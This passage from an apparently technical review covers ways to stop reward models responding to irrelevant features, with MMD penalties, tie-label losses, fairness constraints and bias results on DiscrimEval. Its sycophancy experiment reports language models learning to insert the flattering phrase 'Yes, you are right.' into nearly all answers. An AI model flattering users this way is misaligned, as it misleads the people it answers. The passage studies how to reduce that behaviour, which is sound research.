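They sort the training texts into bins by the feature that should not matter, such as length or the group mentioned. P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum covers all pairs of bins. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between their averages, so average scores of 2.0 and 1.5 would add 0.25λ to the loss. Other forms also respond to differences in spread and shape.

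This penalty compares groups of different texts, not the two members of a pair. Wang and colleagues chose it because some counterfactuals are hard to write. For example, it is hard to turn a 100-word response into the same response in 50 words. The penalty gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can have equal score distributions across groups without being counterfactually invariant.

An *unconditional* version compares all texts in each bin. A *conditional* version compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. The conditional version therefore allows the average score to differ between bins if one contains more good answers.

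To test sycophancy, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of the training examples and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of the prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

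For discrimination, they used 35,567 conversations that mention demographic groups, sorted into 60 bins. The table gives the average effect of gender, race and age on DiscrimEval decisions. The explicit questions state these attributes, while the implicit ones only suggest them, for example through a name.

| Training | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.334 |
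| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 |

On average, both penalties halved the explicit effect compared with the ordinary reward model and also reduced the implicit effect. However, the conditional penalty raised the implicit effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264, and both penalties raised the explicit effect of age from 0.007 to 0.018.

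The results in the first two rows partly match those of Demir and colleagues. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased discrimination when the question stated the group, which is the case they report, but reduced it when the question only implied the group. Their starting model had seen no conversations about people in its latest training, so it had less bias for reinforcement learning to remove. Whether reinforcement learning widens group differences may therefore depend on the starting model and the type of question.

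*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses constraints instead of a penalty. According to Demir and colleagues, the method trains the reward model to satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds or counterfactual fairness. The paper also gives a bound on how much less fair the language model can become when it trains on those rewards. Such a bound would address a weakness of the other methods, which can only test the language model afterwards.

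#### Pairs of answers with a tie label

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train a reward model on pairs of answers that should score the same. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The tie-label loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at Δ = 2. Its gradient is σ(Δ) − ½, which is close to Δ/4 for small differences and never exceeds ½. The tie label therefore acts as a prediction-difference penalty, similar to the Huber loss.

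The difficulty is to find pairs that really are ties. The researchers compared several ways of making them:

- Attach two existing answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is any use.
- Paraphrase an answer, which can accidentally change its content.
- Rewrite the worse answer until its content matches the better one, while keeping its style.

They combined the ties with pairs in which a language model made an answer better or worse in one important respect, such as accuracy. These pairs keep the reward model sensitive to quality, while the ties make it less sensitive to everything else. The first kind of tie gave the best results on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer. For a model based on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8% overall, and from 77.5% to 87.1% on safety questions. The third kind did best on inputs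 with irrelevant changes, such as paraphrases or added text.

Srivastava and colleagues did not test group bias. A developer could extend the method by labelling two answers as tied when they differ only in a sensitive term, after removing pairs in which the term matters. That would stop the reward model from preferring one group's name to another's within the same prompt.

It would not correct the fault that Demir and colleagues measured, where the preference between two answers depends on the group in the *prompt*. The quantity to penalise there is the change in the margin between the answers,

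|[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂)]|.

Prompt-specific constants cancel in each bracket, so the penalty would not be affected by meaningless differences in scale. For the answers in their race comparison, the average change before taking the absolute value was 0.178. Neither the tie labels nor Wang and colleagues' penalty targets this change directly, and a reward model could satisfy both while still favouring different answers for different groups.
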